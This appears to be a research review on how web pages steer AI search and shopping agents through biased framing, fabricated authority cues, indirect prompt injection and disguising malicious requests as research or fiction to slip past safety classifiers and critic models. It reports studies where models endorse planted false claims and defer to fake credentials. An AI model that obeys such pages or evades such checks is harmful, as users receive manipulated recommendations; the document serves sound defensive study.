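# Semantic manipulation of AI agents through web content: biased framing and disguised malicious requests

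## What semantic manipulation of an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that searches, reads and uses tools over several steps to carry out a user's task. Semantic manipulation means influencing such an agent through the meaning and presentation of what it reads. For example, a web page might make a weak product look well tested, or pass off a harmful request as a security exercise. The term comes from *AI Agent Traps*, a paper that five Google DeepMind researchers, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, posted on the preprint server SSRN in March 2026. An attacker can change the agent's answer by writing text that the agent reads, without breaking into any system.

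Publishers have been trying to influence search engines for decades. A newer practice, generative engine optimisation (GEO), is editing web content so that AI search systems cite, use or recommend it more. A search engine gives a person a list of links and leaves them to decide which to believe, whereas an agent reads the pages itself and gives the person a conclusion. As Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, users then stop checking the raw results and rely on the agent's judgement, although anyone can still publish the pages it is based on.

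### How a web page becomes part of an answer

OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) includes a sample request for the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment. The agent first asks the user about things like budget and preferred features, then searches. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the results, and may send more specific queries. For the vacuum, that could mean a general query about noise ratings and then one about a particular model. Anthropic documents much the same process for Claude, which decides when to search, receives the results, and can search again several times within one request.

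Each search returns a ranked list of results. Chen and colleagues divide each result into four fields: the web address, the title, the snippet (the short summary under the title) and, where available, the text of the page. These fields go into the agent's context window, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. The window also contains the user's request, the developer's instructions and whatever the agent has written so far. Markers may show where each part came from, but the model processes everything as one sequence, and no hard barrier prevents text from a web page from affecting what it writes next.

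In the last step, synthesis, the agent combines what it has read into one answer or decision. Here the answer is a buyer's guide with a few top products and their trade-offs. An agent that controls a browser can also put the vacuum in a shopping cart.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, write this loop down formally for agents that compile long research reports. At step *t* the agent has a research state *s*ₜ₋₁, made up of its current plan, the evidence so far and its own working notes. It picks an action *a*ₜ from five options (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesise) and gets an output *o*ₜ. The state then updates:

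*s*ₜ = *U*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

After the final step *T*, the agent writes its report from the state *s*_T. This state contains both outside text from searching and reading and the agent's own writing from planning, analysing and synthesising. So a manufacturer's claim about quietness can enter as page text at step 3, become a line in the agent's notes at step 5, and appear in the buyer's guide as fact without anyone having checked it.

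Outsiders' text therefore enters through search and reading. For the vacuum, the outsiders would include the manufacturer, the retailer, customers who leave reviews, and whoever runs the sites that rank quiet vacuums and earn a commission on sales. Most of them are entitled to write what they do. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists an attacker who legitimately controls the description of their own product as a separate case. This text is hard to keep out. According to OpenAI's announcement, the shopping agent avoids low-quality and spammy sites, but it reads product pages directly, and sellers write those pages.

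Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with modest powers, who can publish pages on the open web but cannot alter the search engine's ranking, take over government or university sites, or see the agent's instructions and memory. But they also assume that at least one of the attacker's pages appears in the results for the relevant queries. Experiments under this assumption measure what a page does once an agent has found it, but not how hard it is to get the page into the results.

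### Planted instructions and inflated evidence

A seller could do two quite different things to that vacuum page. One is to add a line telling AI systems to recommend the vacuum. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, which means placing an instruction in content that an agent reads so that the agent will obey it as if the user had given it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They attributed the attacks to retrieval blurring the line between data and instructions. A conventional program keeps the commands it runs apart from the documents it processes, whereas a language model gets both as text.

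The seller could also make the evidence look stronger without mentioning the AI or giving it a command. The page might cite a noise test by an institute that doesn't exist, or describe the vacuum as the one professionals use. These are authority cues, meaning wording or source details that suggest expertise, official standing or wide acceptance. If the agent then presents the seller's claim to the user as its own recommendation, Chen and colleagues call this endorsement. They note that an agent can reject a planted instruction and still use fabricated evidence in its answer, so resisting injection doesn't guarantee that it will resist authority cues.

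Zhu and colleagues tested the evidence route while excluding instruction-style attacks. They generated documents supporting false conclusions, added them to the pool of sources that research agents could retrieve, and counted how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion rather than merely mentioning or rebutting it. No reports endorsed it when the pool contained no such document, but 54.7% did on average when it contained one. The average was 40.5% when the false material was there from the start, 44.2% when it arrived midway, and much higher when it arrived just before synthesis.

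The documents were fairly easy to recognize as misleading. Zhu and colleagues first had five models with search access check each one, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of the five models then ran the open-source agents in the experiment. These three recognized the documents as misleading when asked directly whether they were true, but often adopted their conclusions during a research task. By default, though, the documents imitated research papers from prestigious institutions, which gave them more apparent authority than a vacuum listing would have.

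Planted instructions are easier to search for on the live web than biased framing. Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. It reported in April 2026 that some sites carry instructions for AI assistants to promote their business over others. Most of what it found was crude, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A page that only exaggerates its evidence contains none of those phrases, so this kind of scan can't measure how common such pages are.

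In practice the two methods mix. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, with a plausible story about why the agent should follow the instruction. OpenAI concludes that detecting these attacks becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. From here on, "semantic manipulation" covers pages with or without an instruction, as long as they influence the agent through meaning and presentation.

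### Three kinds of safety check

A safety check is any mechanism that stops harmful output or actions. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), from the Chrome security team, describes how Google's Chrome browser combines three kinds of check in one agent.

The first defense is the model's own training. Developers expose a model to harmful requests and known attacks until it learns to refuse them, and Google has trained Gemini, the model behind Chrome's agent, on known injections. Most of the attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to extract secret information from a conversation, and OpenAI says that most of those it knows about fail because of safety training.

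A classifier is a separate model that sorts content into malicious and acceptable. Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent processes while the agent plans, and blocks actions prompted by content it classifies as a deliberate attempt to steer the agent away from the user's goal. Parker concedes that the classifier can't flag everything.

A critic model reviews another model's input, output or planned action before it goes ahead. Chrome's version checks whether each proposed action serves what the user wanted, then approves or vetoes it. Google gives this critic only metadata about the action, not web content, so that no page can poison it directly.

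Suppose the vacuum page has inflated its evidence, and the agent has concluded that a fairly loud machine is the quietest on the market. The model has no reason to refuse, because recommending a vacuum is not a harmful request. The classifier looks for text that targets the agent, and a flattering noise figure looks like any other product copy. The critic compares the action with the user's goal, and adding a vacuum to the cart matches a request for a quiet vacuum. Chrome's agent is also designed to stop before a purchase and let the user decide, but the user would be relying on the agent's recommendation. This analysis is inferred from the design and has not been tested. Still, Google built these layers mainly to stop hijacked actions and stolen data rather than biased recommendations.

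If the critic read the page, it could evaluate the evidence directly, but the page could then influence the critic too.

### The "AI Agent Traps" taxonomy

Franklin and colleagues start from the observation that an attacker can leave the model alone and alter its environment. They define a trap as content engineered specifically to misdirect or exploit an AI agent that interacts with it, and sort traps by the part of the agent they target:

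- Content injection traps target perception, by hiding commands in parts of a page that software parses and people don't see.
- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, by shaping the information an agent synthesises so that it arrives at the attacker's conclusion.
- Cognitive state traps corrupt an agent's long-term memory, its knowledge bases or the behaviour it learns from examples and feedback.
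- Behavioural control traps use explicit commands to make the agent act for the attacker, for instance by sending out private data.
- Systemic traps exploit the way many agents react to one another or to the same signal, as when a fabricated financial report sets off a wave of automated selling.
- Human-in-the-loop traps turn the agent against the person supervising it, for example by producing technical summaries that a non-expert will probably approve.

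Within the semantic class, the type they call "biased phrasing, framing and contextual priming" involves filling a source with emotive or authoritative-sounding language to bias the agent's synthesis. They propose that this works statistically, because a model's output tends to reflect the text in its context window. A window full of approving superlatives therefore makes an approving summary more likely. They connect this to the framing effect, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, in which people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented.

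This definition groups emotive tone with authority cues, but they seem worth separating. The name of a testing laboratory is useful evidence about how loud a vacuum is, provided the laboratory exists and ran the test. An agent that gives weight to a fake laboratory is therefore reasoning sensibly from a false premise, which it can correct by checking the source. Checking sources won't help an agent that is swayed by warm adjectives, because they carry no information about how loud the vacuum is.

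The research cited in support is also mixed. It includes findings that shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories, and that models overlook information in the middle of a long input. Such findings show that context affects judgement, but not that a publisher can change a recommendation by rewording a page.

"Oversight and critic evasion" targets the safety checks. The attacker presents a malicious instruction as education, research, fiction, a hypothetical or security testing, so that a check mistakes it for something benign. The model can't verify this claimed purpose from the text alone, but a check can't distrust all such claims either, because many are genuine. Most of the initial hits in Google's scan of the web, for example, were research papers, blog posts and security articles that discuss prompt injection.

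Franklin and colleagues mainly cite studies of jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions. In those studies, the user disguises the request. This leaves open whether the same disguise works when an agent encounters it on a web page while doing a task for someone else.

There is some awkwardness in the category itself. The paper's overview table defines semantic manipulation as corrupting reasoning "without issuing overt commands", which fits biased phrasing well enough, but critic evasion has a malicious instruction at its centre. Franklin and colleagues do allow that traps may overlap. (They also include a third semantic type, persona hyperstition, in which narratives about a model's identity circulate online and feed back into its behaviour.)

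*AI Agent Traps* is a taxonomy. It describes identifying and classifying traps as its primary contribution, and it draws on other people's experiments and reports none of its own. Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. But the paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes more theoretical, and it says that many of the categories still lack standardised benchmarks. Including a mechanism in the taxonomy therefore doesn't show that it works, and the evidence for biased phrasing and critic evasion has to come from the studies that tested them.

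## How wording and source labels change a model's judgement of the same facts

As an example of biased phrasing, Franklin and colleagues describe a page that calls its product "the industry-standard solution". Such phrasing can change a model's answer because of how models generate text.

A language model writes an answer one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, given everything in its context window, then picks one, adds it to the window and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps, where the vertical bar means "given":

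p(answer | question, page) = p(word 1 | question, page) × p(word 2 | question, page, word 1) × …

Two pages that state the same facts in different words are different inputs, so they can produce different probabilities. Suppose two versions of the vacuum page both give the noise level as 68 decibels, but one also calls the vacuum the industry standard for quiet cleaning. The numbers below are invented.

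| What the agent does with the vacuum | Plain page | Page with the added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends it | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mentions it without recommending it | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Leaves it out | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Out of 1,000 users who ask the same question, about 150 more would get a recommendation because of the phrase. None of them could tell that the phrase was the cause, since the plain page also leads to a recommendation 30% of the time. If the developer had set the agent to always give the most likely answer, the phrase would turn every mention into a recommendation, but a slightly weaker phrase might change nothing.

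Researchers therefore have to compare many answers and check how much they vary when the prompt stays the same. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions with known answers, then changed only the labels on the answer options. The model got 39 right each time, but not the same 39. Eleven answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original questions word for word changed four answers.

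The phrase "statistically biases the synthesis", though, describes an effect but not its cause, and in a sense it is true of everything an agent reads. A page that gave the noise level as 62 decibels would also, rightly, shift the probabilities.

### Copying the tone or weighing the label

One possible cause is that models tend to continue text in the style of what came before. A page full of praise therefore makes words of praise more likely in the answer, whatever the model would conclude about the product if asked directly.

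The other is that the model treats the label as evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all vacuums are quiet, and that "industry standard" appears on 30% of pages for quiet vacuums and 20% of pages for loud ones. By Bayes' rule, the phrase raises the probability that a vacuum is quiet from 50% to 60%:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

A model trained on web pages could learn a correlation like this, and using it would be reasonable. But once sellers of loud vacuums add the phrase just as often, it carries no information and the probability should go back to 50%. Anyone who knows about the old correlation can exploit a model that still relies on it.

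Several results would help show whether a model is copying the tone of a text or treating its source label as evidence. If a label changes a score or a multiple-choice answer, copying tone is a poor explanation, because the answer contains no prose to carry the tone. If the effect grows with the rank of the source while the rest of the wording stays fixed, the model is probably using the label as evidence. Warm praise without a source should mainly affect a model that copies tone. Telling the model that nobody has checked the claim should weaken the effect if the model is using the label as evidence, but not if it is copying tone.

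### Identical texts under different authors

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested how models' agreement with a text changes when only its stated author changes. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral's large model. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800 statements. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition, the prompt named no author. In the others, it named an author such as "a person", a person from China, France or the US, or one of the models. Most of these attributions were false.

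When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. When it attributed the same statements to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.2 percentage points overall. On politics and international relations it fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

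Individual cases were more extreme. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 0.85 when the author was described as "a person" to 0 for "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author was described as "from the USA".

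These explanations suggest that the models were judging whether the statement suited its supposed author. Copying can't explain the drop, since the text was the same and the answer was a number. But the prompt asked how far the model agreed, not how good the argument was, and a model might take the mention of an author as a hint about whose viewpoint to adopt. The design is also a weak test of flattering labels, because agreement was already above 90% and even the most prestigious author could have added only a few points.

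*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports the closest thing to a replication on 2026 models, a preregistered follow-up with a different design that includes GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Loi attributed texts taking opposite positions to sources expected to hold different views, and obtained 2,976 usable ratings, each in a separate request. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the scores were 0.742 and 0.721.

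The gap between the two organisations was −0.280 for one text and +0.021 for the other, a difference of −0.301. A simple preference for one organisation would have produced about the same gap for both texts, so the effect of the source depended on what the text said. This fits the examples from Germani and Spitale. GPT-4o did not show this effect and stayed below Loi's threshold of 0.05 on every pair tested. Loi had no condition without a source, so we can't tell from the scores whether naming College Republicans helped the argument or naming CODEPINK hurt it.

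In an earlier, exploratory test by Loi, one label did raise a rating. Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's limit on public debt at 0.65 with no author, and at 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician known for fiscal conservatism. The model reasoned that if even he supported reform, the economic case must be strong. The attribution was made up, though the inference would be sensible if Lindner had really made the argument. The model also gave its ratings one after another in a single conversation, so earlier ones may have affected later ones.

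### Authority when the rest of the wording stays fixed

A seller's page is more likely to claim expertise than a nationality or a political party. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions in maths, law and medicine, each followed by a one-line hint stating which answer a certain person thought was right. Only the person's rank and the suggested answer varied. With no hint, a small DeepSeek model answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. A wrong hint from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, while the same hint from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. A correct hint from the physician raised it by 38.1 points.

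This looks much more like weighing evidence than copying, since a model that just repeated the suggested letter would do so for the student too. Developers can't simply train models to ignore credentials, because giving weight to them helps when the expert is right. However, Mammen and colleagues read the probabilities of the answer letters directly and did not let the models write out a solution. An agent that works through the evidence first might rely less on credentials.

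In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer freely. They then added a note saying that a verified source gave a particular wrong answer. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such effect. In the five open-weight models (those whose internal workings anyone can inspect), they also varied the wording of the note but kept the wrong answer the same. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and describing the source as "verified" changed the most.

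A verified source also sounds confident and positive, so the effect could still come from tone. To check, they looked at the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for prompts with and without a source note and took the difference, which gives a direction *v* (scaled to length 1). They then removed that direction from the model's activations *h* while it answered:

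*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Removing the authority direction from Qwen3.5 reduced its agreement with the wrong source on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. The effect was smaller in three other models, and Gemma-4 barely changed. Kumar and Chopra then built similar directions for emotional tone from a dictionary of words rated for pleasantness and intensity. These hardly overlapped with the authority direction, and removing them did not reduce agreement with the wrong source.

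This is the best evidence that authority and emotional tone work differently inside a model, at least in the four models where the intervention worked. But the comparison was between a note and no note, so the direction partly reflects whether an answer has any outside support, not only how authoritative that support sounds.

Labelling a claim as unchecked may not make a model less likely to accept it. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to report the colour code assigned to an item, or to abstain if it had no sufficient basis for an answer. The model adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code arrived as the result of a tool call, and in 15 of 24 when the result also carried several extra fields, including one that marked it "unchecked".

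The warning had some effect but was badly targeted. Abstentions rose from 11 to 18 out of 36, but correct answers fell from 11 to 3 out of 12 in the trials where the code was right. The extra fields were added together, so it is hard to say which of them mattered. The samples were also small, and when Bronder repeated the test four days later, the adoption rate for ordinary tool results halved to 7 in 24. In a separate run, the model had a tool for checking the code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code. Claude Opus 5 was apparently willing to look for better evidence when it could, but an agent comparing vacuums rarely has a tool that returns the true noise level.

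### Comparative words and distressing stories

The clearest sign of copying comes from simple maths problems. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) wrote 300 problems about two people who each spend money, time or something else. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each problem came in 14 versions, some with a leading question or remark containing "more", "less" or "equal". They tested two models from each of the GPT, Claude and Qwen families.

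The error rate for each of the three answers is how often the model gave that answer on problems where it was wrong. "More", for instance, was wrong in 213 of the 300 problems. When models had to reply in one word, their errors generally shifted towards the cue word. Wrong "equal" answers were rare without a cue, but reached 94% in the worst case with one. Letting the models reason step by step in free text brought most error rates below 30%.

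Shafiei and colleagues noticed that when the models had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed format, they often calculated correctly and then phrased the result with the cue word. If the second person had spent more and the prompt emphasised "less", a model might write that the first person spent less, which is true but counts as an error. In these cases the wording changed only how the model expressed its conclusion.

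The main result is harder to interpret because, in the paper's examples, the cue describes the first person while the scored answer describes the second. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" 45.5% of the time with no cue, 24.9% after a closing remark with "more" and 58.2% after one with "less", which is the opposite of what copying the cue would produce. A model that treated the remark as true would behave this way, because if the first person usually spends less, the second probably spends more. So even this experiment does not separate the two explanations.

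In one study, models summarising product reviews toned down praise more often than they added it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and used another model to classify the sentiment before and after. Three of the four kept the sentiment in about 85% of cases, as any faithful summary would. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6–7% of summaries for those three models and 21% for the fourth. Neutral reviews became positive in fewer than 3%. This suggests that the models don't simply pick up approving language from the text they summarise.

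Neither explanation accounts well for the finding by Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) that distressing stories led shopping agents to choose less nutritious groceries. The stories contained no information about food, and the agents could not copy a story's tone in a basket of groceries. Perhaps the stories changed what kind of character the model was continuing, since people in distress often eat badly in the text that models learn from. *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (2023) had already reported that anxious text changed GPT-3.5's choices in a task about exploring options.

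Models may also treat emotional wording as a request to show that emotion. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives the example of a model that reasons that it should accept a gamble, then declines because it infers that the user wants it to show fear. A distressing story on a product page would give an agent less reason to infer that the user wants this, because the user didn't write the story.

### How far the human comparison goes

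In the best-known problem from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper, people choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. The same programmes can also be described by how many will die: 400 for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Given this description, most people choose the gamble. The usual explanation is that people avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses.

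A model can produce the same pattern for other reasons, such as having learned from text written by people who think this way. Most of the experiments above also don't really test this effect. "Saves 200" and "400 will die" are logically equivalent, whereas "a physician thinks the answer is B" adds a claim that could be true and relevant. The maths problems come closest to the original, though their leading remarks add claims too. For source labels, a better human parallel is a 2018 study by Hanel and colleagues, described by Loi, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial sayings when they came from politicians of their own party.

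In these experiments, as with a hostile web page, someone puts words in the context window and the model's judgement shifts. But in most of the experiments, the person asking the question supplied the label. A model has some reason to believe a user who says that a physician wrote something, and much less reason to believe a web page about vacuums that says so about itself. Kumar and Chopra also tested their note in a block marked as a retrieved document, although no search took place. Removing a similar direction there still reduced agreement with the wrong answer by roughly 20–31 points, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on who supplies the label.

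The experiments also leave out competition. A rater sees one text, but a shopping agent may read ten pages that all claim to be the industry standard, in which case the phrase gives none of them an advantage. However, the reported averages may understate what a determined seller could achieve, because researchers test a few labels chosen in advance, while a seller can try dozens of wordings and keep the one that works best.

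Ratings may also be a poor guide to decisions. Across 40 model versions, Satla and Nagaraj found that models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own rather than another model's. But in a matched test, all 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. The errors may have been too easy to correct for a difference to show. In a navigation task, however, a misleading route recommendation reduced success by 18.8 points for Cohere's Command A and 13.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with no advice, even when the full map and the rewards were visible.

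A closer test would change one phrase on a real page and watch what an agent does. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) presents ABxLab, software for such tests that intercepts web pages and alters them just before the agent sees them. The paper builds on experiments by Cherep and colleagues in a controlled environment, where small changes in how choices were presented affected agents' decisions significantly more than people's. Researchers using ABxLab can keep the rival products on the page, although someone still chooses the page where the agent starts.

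## Whether authoritative wording makes a page count for more in AI search answers

A seller who calls a vacuum "the industry-standard solution" hopes that AI search systems will give the page more room in their answers or recommend the vacuum earlier in them. In *GEO* (2023, final version 2024), Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues ran the first large experiment on edits like this and coined the term "generative engine optimisation". They found little benefit from an authoritative tone, and most later experiments have shown no benefit or a loss.

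### The 2023 experiment

For each of 1,000 test queries, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and the text of the top five Google results, and asked for an answer that cited its sources after every sentence. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and generated the answer again. They tested nine kinds of rewrite separately, one of which made the page more persuasive and authoritative. Others added statistics, quotations or citations, stuffed the page with keywords, or changed its style, for example by simplifying the language.

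Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, credits a page for every sentence that cites it, with more credit for longer and earlier sentences. For an answer of *N* sentences:

score = Σ (words in the sentence × e^(−position/*N*)) ÷ words in the whole answer

The sum runs over the sentences that cite the page, and pages cited in the same sentence split its words. The scores are finally scaled so that all the pages in an answer add up to 100. Suppose a three-sentence answer about quiet vacuums draws on a retailer and a review site:

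| Sentence | Page it cites | Words | Weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retailer | 20 | e^(−1/3) = 0.72 | 14.3 |
| 2 | Review site | 10 | e^(−2/3) = 0.51 | 5.1 |
| 3 | Review site | 20 | e^(−1) = 0.37 | 7.4 |

The review site accounts for 60% of the words, but the retailer gets 53% of the weighted total (14.3 out of 26.8) because it comes first. Aggarwal and colleagues gave earlier text more weight because they assumed that people pay more attention to the start of an answer, but they didn't test this on readers.

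They also had GPT-3.5 judge each citation on seven aspects, such as its relevance and how likely a user would be to click on it. They called the result subjective impression, and scaled it to match the other measure. These are the averages for the unedited page and five of the rewrites:

| Rewrite | Position-adjusted word count | Subjective impression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 20.2 |
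| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.9 |
| Added citations | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | 24.7 |

Adding quotations raised the main score by 41%, while an authoritative tone raised it by only about 10%. The paper's results table lists the authoritative tone among the "high-performing" methods, but the text reports no significant improvement and concludes that these systems are already somewhat robust to such changes. A second set of results, with error margins, fits the text better: authoritative pages scored 21.1 ± 0.8 and unedited ones 19.8 ± 0.6. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, notes that people often turn the 41% figure into a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

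Single examples can look much more impressive. In one, a page stating that the Jacksonville Jaguars had never played in a Super Bowl gained 89.1% in visibility after an authoritative rewrite added praise for the team's "prowess and determination".

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran 200 queries on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, where the authoritative rewrite raised the main score from 24.1 to 25.9. They had to upload the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't select the pages either.

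### Relevance counts for more than signs of credibility

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, measured how a model answers when two web pages disagree. They collected real web paragraphs on yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The model read one paragraph from each side and had to answer yes or no. They tested each paragraph against at least five opposing ones, showing each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these tests in which the model's answer agreed with it.

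They then edited the paragraphs that argued for "yes". As a control, they added a line thanking the reader, which should affect neither style nor relevance. Compared with this control, edits that people might find convincing, such as adding scientific references or making the text sound more objective, had a neutral or negative effect. But adding one line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially.

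That line contains no evidence, so even an empty phrase can sway a model. But this one worked by making the page look relevant rather than authoritative. A model that has to choose between two paragraphs may follow the one that most obviously answers the question.

The five models date from 2023 or earlier, and the prompt told them to use only the text provided. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate directly how convincing each paragraph was, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the win rates. This is another reason not to assume that a label that raises a model's rating of a text will also change its answer.

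### Authoritative rewrites and places in a ranking

A seller may care more about whether the product comes first than about how many words an answer gives to a page. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, therefore measured how many places a rewrite moved a page up or down in the order of citations. They used more than 1,900 queries, covering product recommendations (retail goods, video games and books) and question answering (general web questions, news and debates). GPT-4o-mini rewrote the pages, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the answers.

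With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a statistically significant improvement. Two came from putting a summary for language models at the top of the page, and one from combining many edits. An authoritative tone changed the average position by between −0.04 and +0.11 places. With Haiku, no method helped significantly, and product pages with an authoritative tone fell by 0.20 to 0.53 places. The significance test covered only improvements, so it can't show whether those drops were due to chance.

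By contrast, moving a page to the top of the context raised it by 0.70 to 2.77 places with GPT-4o-mini. For retail products, the gain was about 25 times the gain from an authoritative rewrite.

Puerto and colleagues reasonably attribute the difference from the 2023 results to the choice of measure, since a model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier. They also argue, less convincingly, that Aggarwal's scores generally fall once position is taken into account. But added quotations raised the plain word count from 19.5 to 27.8 and the position-adjusted count from 19.3 to 27.2, almost the same gain.

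In another test, competing sellers copied a successful method. For the two best methods, the average gain shrank as more of the ten sellers adopted them and approached zero when all ten did, because one product can only move up in a ranking if another moves down.

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, tested newer models on shopping requests based on Reddit posts. Each request came with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 requests, GPT-4.1 rewrote one listing, and five models ranked the ten products before and after the change. An authoritative tone lowered the product's average rank with all five:

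| Model doing the ranking | Change in places |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −1.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.07 |

The loss for Llama is within the margin of error. Writing the listing like an advertisement was worse, costing 1.17 to 2.29 places.

These were two of the fifteen rules of thumb tested. Martinez, citing the 2025 version of the paper, counts ten of the fifteen as neutral or harmful. In the revised version, eleven did worse than a one-sentence request to make the listing rank higher.

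Some of the loss may come from the ranking prompt, which included an instruction to rank manipulative descriptions lower. An ordinary shopping assistant might not have that instruction. The choice of rewriting model also matters. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5's rewrites gained an average of 0.56 places, while GPT-4.1's lost 0.03 and GPT-4o-mini's lost 0.36. Puerto and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for all their rewrites, so their disappointing results may partly reflect a weak rewriting model.

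### How much position matters

The largest of these experiments, reported in *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026), ran 252,000 trials on six models. The researchers started with 100 product reviews, replaced the brand names with invented ones, and generated pairs of pages that differed in just one of 18 factors. They gave the model both pages as search results and recorded which one it cited first. The researchers work at Sprinklr, a software company that has tried out the resulting checklist internally.

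Four factors mattered in all six models: being on topic, giving a price, having a recent date and coming first in the list. The odds of a model citing the first listed page before the second were at least 1,795 to 1.

Those odds probably overstate the effect in real searches. When two pages are otherwise equivalent, a model has little else to base its choice on, and most answers in the experiment cited only one page. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports a test that used eight real pages for each of 100 questions and put every page in every position. ChatGPT's model cited a given page in 60% of answers when the page came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited a given page in 57–59% of answers regardless of its position.

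Presentation mattered more than position in *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a test of Google's Gemma 4. The framing of a source shifted the model's answer by 1.054 nats (natural-log units), while its position shifted the answer by only 0.265. If these figures are changes in log-odds, framing changed the odds by a factor of about 2.9 and position by about 1.3. The position effect also varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and how much text the two documents shared, so the benefit of putting a page first is not fixed, even for a single model.

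### Whether the page reaches the model at all

All of these experiments place the page in the context window. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), this is the standard way to evaluate GEO methods, because it separates the effect of an edit from changes in the search results. But on the open web, an edit can also affect whether the search system finds the page.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, built a complete search system around 171,003 web pages to test this. It works in three stages:

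1. A retriever finds candidate pages by matching words in the query.
2. A second model, the reranker, judges how relevant the candidates are and puts them in order.
3. GPT-5-mini reads the ten best and writes an answer with citations.

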